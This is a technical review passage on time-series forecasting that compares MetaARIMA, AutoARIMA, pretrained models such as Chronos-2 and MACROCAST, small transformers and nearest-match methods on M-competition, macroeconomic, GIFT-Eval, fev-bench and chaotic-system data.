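MetaARIMA chooses the orders of an ARIMA model using results from other series. To build it, Cerqueira and colleagues fitted up to 400 ARIMA models to each of 95,000 M4 series and recorded which ones ranked in the top quarter for accuracy on held-out data. They then trained a model to predict which ones would rank that high from 42 features of a series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality.

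For a new series, MetaARIMA shortlists 25 promising and varied sets of orders. It fits them to a short stretch of recent data, drops the half with the worst AICc, doubles the amount of data and repeats until one set remains. It then forecasts with an ordinary ARIMA model fitted to that series. The table gives average MASE on three older collections of series.

| Data set | AutoARIMA | MetaARIMA | Change in error | Automatic Theta |
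|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 monthly | 0.916 | 0.871 | −4.9% | 0.923 |
| M1 quarterly | 1.688 | 1.703 | +0.9% | 1.667 |
| M1 yearly | 3.791 | 3.820 | +0.8% | 3.659 |
| M3 monthly | 0.737 | 0.714 | −3.1% | 0.724 |
| M3 quarterly | 1.233 | 1.140 | −7.6% | 1.119 |
| M3 yearly | 3.131 | 3.090 | −1.3% | 2.610 |
| Tourism monthly | 1.217 | 1.166 | −4.2% | 1.435 |
| Tourism quarterly | 1.618 | 1.495 | −7.6% | 1.648 |
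| Tourism yearly | 3.635 | 3.477 | −4.3% | 3.448 |

MetaARIMA beat AutoARIMA on seven data sets, with errors 1% to 8% lower. Both methods end with a single ARIMA model, so the gain comes from choosing better orders, with a somewhat different range of candidates to choose from. However, an automatic version of Theta was more accurate than MetaARIMA on five data sets, including all three yearly ones.

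On the monthly data, MetaARIMA came close to the pretrained model Chronos-2, which scored 0.867 on M1, 0.693 on M3 and 1.166 on Tourism. These data sets are old and public, so Chronos-2's training data may have included them and improved its scores. MetaARIMA also beat Moirai 2 on two of the three data sets and TimesFM on all three.

A more exhaustive search for the model that best fits past data is unlikely to achieve the same gain. When Cerqueira and colleagues varied the length of MetaARIMA's shortlist, accuracy improved up to about 20 or 30 candidates and then declined. With more candidates, one is more likely to score well on AICc by luck. Accuracy also fell when they compared all 25 candidates on the full record at once instead of eliminating them in stages.

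## How do these models compare on multivariate, long-horizon and chaotic data?

On typical monthly series with a long history, AutoARIMA is about as accurate as the best pretrained models. Linear models are more likely to fall behind when there are many series, the forecast horizon is long, or the dependence is nonlinear.

### Economic data as forecasters saw it

Revisions by statistical agencies, like contamination, are a problem in testing forecasts of economic panels. The average revision to GDP growth exceeds one percentage point at an annual rate. A model trained on revised figures uses information that no forecaster had at the time.

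Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar designed their pretrained model, *MACROCAST*, to avoid both problems. They used the version of FRED-MD, a database of about 120 monthly US series, that was available each month from August 1999 to December 2024. From each version they forecast the current month and the next 12, leaving out January to June 2020. They measured the errors against figures published about six months after the target date.

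MACROCAST is a recurrent neural network, which processes a series month by month and updates a fixed-size summary of the past. It has one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Amazon's Chronos-2. Its developers first trained it on about ten million artificial series. For each new version of the database, they then trained it further on 2,100 panels generated from the data available at that date. Autoregressions with two lags produced 400 of the panels, Bayesian VARs 500 and factor models 300. The other 900 were spliced together from random stretches of the real data.

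Linear models therefore generated 57% of the panels. In effect, the network learns from many versions of the classical models at once, whereas a forecaster usually has to choose one.

The table gives root mean squared errors relative to an AR(1), as the median over 123 series. Values below 1 indicate smaller errors than the AR(1)'s.

| Model | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
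| Bayesian VAR | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Moirai 2 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

MACROCAST's gains are widespread but small. It beat the AR(1) in about 80% of combinations of series and horizon, and for 86% of the series at the one-month horizon. The Bayesian VAR beat the AR(1) for 53% of the series at one month and only 17% at twelve. But MACROCAST's typical error was only 3% below the AR(1)'s at one month and 0.5% below it at twelve. Its gain was significant at the 10% level for more than half of the series only in forecasts of the current month and the next.

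Results for individual series vary much more. These are the one-month ratios for four closely watched series:

| Series | Bayesian VAR | Factor model | Chronos-2 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | 0.855 | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.747 |
| Industrial production | 0.962 | 0.967 | 1.011 | 0.987 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.814 | 0.938 | 0.811 | 0.958 |
| Federal funds rate | 1.557 | 1.576 | 0.874 | 0.863 |

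The Bayesian VAR was the best of the four for industrial production and practically level with Chronos-2 for unemployment. For the federal funds rate, its error was 56% larger than the AR(1)'s, more likely because of the set-up than because the panel has more than 100 series. Carriero and colleagues ran the Bayesian VAR on transformed data, in which most series are changes, and they point to this as a possible explanation. They also used priors that favour unit roots, which suit levels better than changes. The large Bayesian VAR of Bańbura and colleagues, which used levels, beat a random walk for the same rate one month ahead.

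The AR(1) may be a weak benchmark too. In the earlier example of a noisy economic series, the best linear model's typical error was about 5% below that of an AR(1), a larger gain than MACROCAST's median. The factor model partly tests this, because it also chooses how many of a series' own lags to use. It gained only 2% at one month and nothing at three. The comparison did not include AutoARIMA.

Chronos-2 did best on housing, where its median ratio fell from 0.884 at one month to 0.762 at twelve months. MACROCAST's ratio at twelve months was 0.921. Carriero and colleagues suggest that part of Chronos-2's advantage could come from its broader training data. Contamination cannot explain MACROCAST's results, because its training used no later or revised data. Hindsight entered only through a few human choices, such as which transformation to apply to each series.

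### Crises and changing processes

MACROCAST's lead over the AR(1) was largest around the 2001 recession and the 2008–2009 financial crisis. In the calm years of the mid-2000s and from 2016 to 2019, the AR(1) was hard to beat. But a pretrained model doesn't always forecast better when conditions change. For the federal funds rate, MACROCAST did clearly better than the AR(1) during the cuts of 2008–2009 but substantially worse during the steady rises of 2022–2023.

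Guerron-Quintana, Kumar and Liang compared Chronos-2 with Bayesian VARs in a 2026 working paper, using small, medium and large sets of FRED-MD series. According to *MACROCAST*'s summary, Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, and its advantage was greatest in crises. This suggests that a pretrained model may handle a changing process better than fixed linear coefficients can. The evidence is weaker than *MACROCAST*'s, however, because Chronos-2's training data may include those crises. The comparison is also not fully independent, because Guerron-Quintana worked on Chronos-2 under an appointment at Amazon, according to the model's first report, *Chronos-2* (2025).

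Guerron-Quintana and colleagues also fine-tuned Chronos-2 by continuing its training on a short macroeconomic sample. Its forecasts got worse for most combinations of series and horizon. They attribute this to the model overfitting to one short history and losing some of what it had learned from a much wider collection of data. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024), Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar had already found little benefit from fine-tuning large models. MACROCAST avoids relying on one history by fine-tuning on many plausible generated ones, each 400 months long.

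The Bank for International Settlements fine-tuned its own model, BISTRO, on its macroeconomic data and tested it on the 2021 surge in inflation. Standard benchmarks forecast a return to the mean, while BISTRO correctly forecast that high inflation would persist. BISTRO therefore succeeded on a changing process, but only in a single episode that its developers already knew about. A random walk would also have forecast that inflation would stay high, so the comparison depends on the choice of benchmark.

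### Small neural networks against a lasso

Contamination is not an issue if each model is trained only on the series it forecasts. Chen and Wang compared models trained this way on three monthly US series: inflation, industrial production growth and the federal funds rate. The data start in 1960, and the test period is 2020 to 2024.

Their linear model is a direct lasso, which fits a separate regression for each forecast horizon using the last 24 months of all three series. They compared it with two small transformers, neural networks that use attention to weight past observations. One treats each month as a separate input. The other divides the past 24 months into two 12-month patches and forecasts each series from its own history. Each network has fewer than 3,000 parameters.

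The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points. Inflation and growth are monthly changes at an annual rate.

| Series | Months ahead | Lasso | Transformer, single months | Transformer, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 1 | 3.37 | 3.68 | 3.33 |
| Inflation | 12 | 4.15 | 5.22 | 4.20 |
| Production growth | 1 | 27.99 | 33.54 | 27.08 |
| Production growth | 12 | 11.17 | 29.28 | 11.06 |
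| Interest rate | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Interest rate | 12 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 2.23 |

The patched transformer beat the lasso in seven of the eight comparisons for inflation and production growth, over horizons of 1, 3, 6 and 12 months. For the interest rate, it did worse than both the lasso and the single-month transformer at every horizon. Those two models forecast the change from the latest value and add it to that value, as a model with one difference would. The patched transformer forecasts the level directly, which is risky for a series that behaves much like a random walk. Over all twelve combinations of series and horizon, the average error relative to a no-change forecast was 0.80 for the lasso, 0.93 for the single-month transformer and 0.99 for the patched one.

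Nonlinearity therefore brought small gains for two series, while how the models handled a near unit root mattered more for the third. The test is small, with at most 60 forecast dates, and includes neither an ordinary VAR nor a pretrained model. Chen and Wang designed the patched transformer after seeing the first results for 2020–2024, although they selected its settings on earlier data.

The lasso's error for production growth is much lower at twelve months than at one because the two tests cover different periods, not because the distant future was easier to forecast. The one-month test starts with January 2020, so it includes the collapse in output that spring. The first twelve-month forecast is for December 2020, after the collapse.

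### Does information from other series help?

Chronos-2 can forecast a series from its own past alone or also use related series. It alternates between attention over time within each series and attention across the series in a group. Unlike in a VAR, adding a series doesn't add coefficients to estimate, because the model's parameters stay fixed.

*Chronos-2* (2026), a later paper on the model, tests this on the components of German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025. Given one series at a time, the model was about as accurate as AutoARIMA, AutoETS and a version of Theta. Adding the related components improved its forecasts significantly. This is evidence that it can use a multivariate panel without the estimation burden that limits a VAR. But nearly all of the test period precedes the model's release in October 2025, so its training data may have included some of the test data.

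The same paper compares Chronos-2 with the RespiCast ensemble on weekly rates of respiratory illness in 31 European countries. When Chronos-2 forecast each country from its own data alone, it was competitive one week ahead and significantly better at longer horizons. A weak baseline is unlikely to explain this, because RespiCast combines epidemiological and statistical models and produces forecasts for practical use. Adding data from other countries improved Chronos-2's forecasts further. Epidemics spread across borders, so one country's recent cases can help to predict another's.

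### GIFT-Eval and fev-bench

Public benchmarks cover far more kinds of data. GIFT-Eval has 97 forecasting tasks from 23 data sets in seven fields, with observations spaced from seconds to years apart. Its main score is the geometric mean, over all tasks, of a model's quantile loss divided by that of the seasonal naive forecast. The loss is calculated at nine quantiles, from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

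The table combines figures that Chen and Wang computed from files dated July 2026 with later figures from *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), a report on another family of pretrained models. The figures agree for the models that appear in both sources.

| Method | Type | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | Statistical | 1.000 |
| AutoARIMA | Statistical | 0.912 |
| DeepAR | Neural, trained on each data set | 0.853 |
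| DLinear | Linear, trained on each data set | 0.846 |
| N-BEATS | Neural, trained on each data set | 0.816 |
| Moirai 2 | Pretrained | 0.516 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 0.490 |
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 0.485 |
| t0-beta | Pretrained | 0.474 |
| TimesFM-3 | Pretrained | 0.456 |

TimesFM-3 led the pretrained models in September, before Mistral's Timestral took first place in October. Its loss was half AutoARIMA's, although the two performed equally well on monthly M4 data with long histories.

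The kind of data probably explains much of this difference. Hourly electricity demand has a daily cycle of 24 steps and a weekly cycle of 168, but a standard seasonal ARIMA model has only one seasonal period and becomes slow to estimate when that period is long. A pretrained model was trained on many series with several cycles and can take a long history as input, such as up to 8,192 past values for the t0 models.

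AutoARIMA's score is also worse than it should be. As Chen and Wang point out, the benchmark uses the seasonal naive result in place of any statistical run that exceeds a time limit, and the files don't show where this happened. If it happened in half of the tasks, AutoARIMA's score on the other half would be 0.83. It would have to have happened in about 87% of the tasks for AutoARIMA's score on the rest to match Chronos-2's overall score of 0.485. The time limit is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two models.

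Some of the other baselines may have a different disadvantage. If a method produces only a point forecast, the benchmark uses that value for all nine quantiles. For a normally distributed outcome, this makes the loss 29% higher than that of a forecast with the same median and the correct spread. If DLinear's score includes the full penalty, the correct spread would lower it from 0.846 to about 0.65, which is still much worse than the pretrained models' scores.

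The documentation for Moirai 2, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 states that their training data exclude the test outcomes. Moirai 2's training data do include earlier observations from the same series. Nobody has independently audited the full training data.

GIFT-Eval is a limited test of multivariate forecasting because few of its series come with useful outside variables. The fev-bench benchmark is more relevant, since 68 of its 100 tasks have several target series or additional explanatory series. Its skill score is the percentage by which a model's quantile loss is below the seasonal naive forecast's, again using a geometric mean.

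In the March 2026 slides *Chronos-2*, Guerron (2026) gives skill scores of 47.3% for Chronos-2, 42.6% for TiRex and 42.3% for TimesFM-2.5. By September, the leading model's score was about 48.7%. Meyer, Sole and colleagues leave statistical methods out of their rankings because, they say, pretrained models consistently beat these methods on the public leaderboards.

TiRex came second in March even though it uses only one series at a time, so most of the advantage over simple methods comes from better single-series forecasts. Related series also help. When Meyer, Sole and colleagues gave t0-alpha explanatory series whose future values were known, such as planned promotions, its skill rose by 6.3 points on the 30 tasks that had them. Explanatory series with only past values added 2.7 points.

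### Long horizons

Transformers first seemed to have a clear advantage in long forecasts. Attention can directly link any two dates in the input, however far apart they are. In its basic form, it compares every pair of dates, so an input of 336 values needs about 113,000 comparisons. In the early 2020s, researchers developed versions that needed less computation. Informer kept only the most informative comparisons, Autoformer separated trend from season within the model, and FEDformer worked with frequencies instead of dates. All three papers reported better long-range forecasts than the original transformer.

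Zeng and colleagues then showed that a much simpler model, DLinear, matched or beat these transformers on the benchmarks they tested, as Chen and Wang recount. DLinear splits the recent past into a trend and a remainder. For each future step, it forecasts each part as a weighted sum of that part's past values, then adds the two forecasts. Forecasting 96 steps from 336 past values takes about 65,000 weights. Because each future step has its own weights, DLinear is a form of direct forecasting, which economists had long used.

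This result is mainly evidence about nonlinearity. The transformers could represent nonlinear dependence, but this gave them no advantage over a linear model on these data. Zeng and colleagues also questioned how well the transformers used the order of the observations and longer histories. Contamination played no part, because the models had no pretraining on other data. The early transformers had looked strong partly because their developers compared them with weak baselines.

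Later transformers changed the network's inputs. PatchTST groups consecutive values into patches, so each input describes a short stretch of the series instead of a single value. With patches of 12, the 336 values become 28 inputs and need only 784 comparisons. PatchTST also forecasts each series from only its own history, using the same parameters for every series. This discards information from other series but can reduce overfitting, the same trade-off as between separate autoregressions and a VAR. iTransformer instead treats each series' whole history as one input and uses attention to compare the series. Chen and Wang conclude that neither design is better in general.

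Reversible normalisation also helps the network handle shifts in level. It subtracts the mean of the recent window and divides by its standard deviation before the network makes a forecast, then reverses both steps. If every value in the window rises by 20, the forecast rises by 20 too. This protects the forecast from a break once the window contains only later data. It does not show whether the series has a unit root or will return to its old level.

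Pretraining then widened the gap with DLinear on GIFT-Eval, though those scores combine short and long horizons. Some pretrained models are still weaker on long forecasts. In the simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, TimesFM-3 lost its worst-case advantage over AutoARIMA beyond 24 steps.

A network can produce only a limited number of steps at once, up to 1,024 for the t0 models. For longer forecasts, the t0 models feed their own output back in as if it were data, much as ARIMA does. Feeding back only the median can make the forecast too smooth. Chronos-2 and t0 instead continue a separate path from each of several quantiles, which carries the uncertainty forward but takes more computation.

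### Chaotic systems

On the logistic map from earlier, xₜ₊₁ = 4xₜ(1 − xₜ), a nonlinear method can forecast more accurately than ARIMA until small errors grow too large. ARIMA's mean squared error is 0.125 at every horizon, and the naive forecast's is 0.25.

A simple nonlinear alternative, which doesn't require the equation, is to find the past value closest to the latest one and use what followed it as the forecast. The table gives this method's approximate mean squared error for two record lengths, assuming no measurement noise.

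| Steps ahead | ARIMA | Naive | Closest match in 1,000 values | Closest match in 100,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.000002 | below 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.0006 | below 0.000001 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.035 | 0.000004 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.00006 |
| 15 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.052 |
| 20 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Copying what followed the closest past match beats ARIMA for nine steps with 1,000 values and for 15 steps with 100,000. Each doubling of the record halves the typical distance to the closest match, but that distance then doubles at every step, so the extra data gains only one step. Beyond those horizons, copying is as bad as the naive forecast, and ARIMA's constant forecast is better.

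The logistic map has only one variable. With more variables, close matches become much rarer, so the number of dimensions limits nonlinear forecasts too. If a system's state is spread evenly over d dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest match takes about 2ᵈ times as much data. In five dimensions, a forecast therefore needs about 32 times as much data to allow the error one more doubling before it becomes too large.

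Zhang and Gilpin tested pretrained models on a larger scale, using 135 simulated systems, in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2024). The original Chronos model was competitive with models trained separately on each system, especially when training data was limited. Its forecasts also kept the general shape of the system's motion after they diverged from its actual path. In *Context parroting* (2025), the same researchers found that pretrained models often forecast such systems by copying from the history they are given. A simple method that did only this was more accurate than the pretrained models and needed far less computation.
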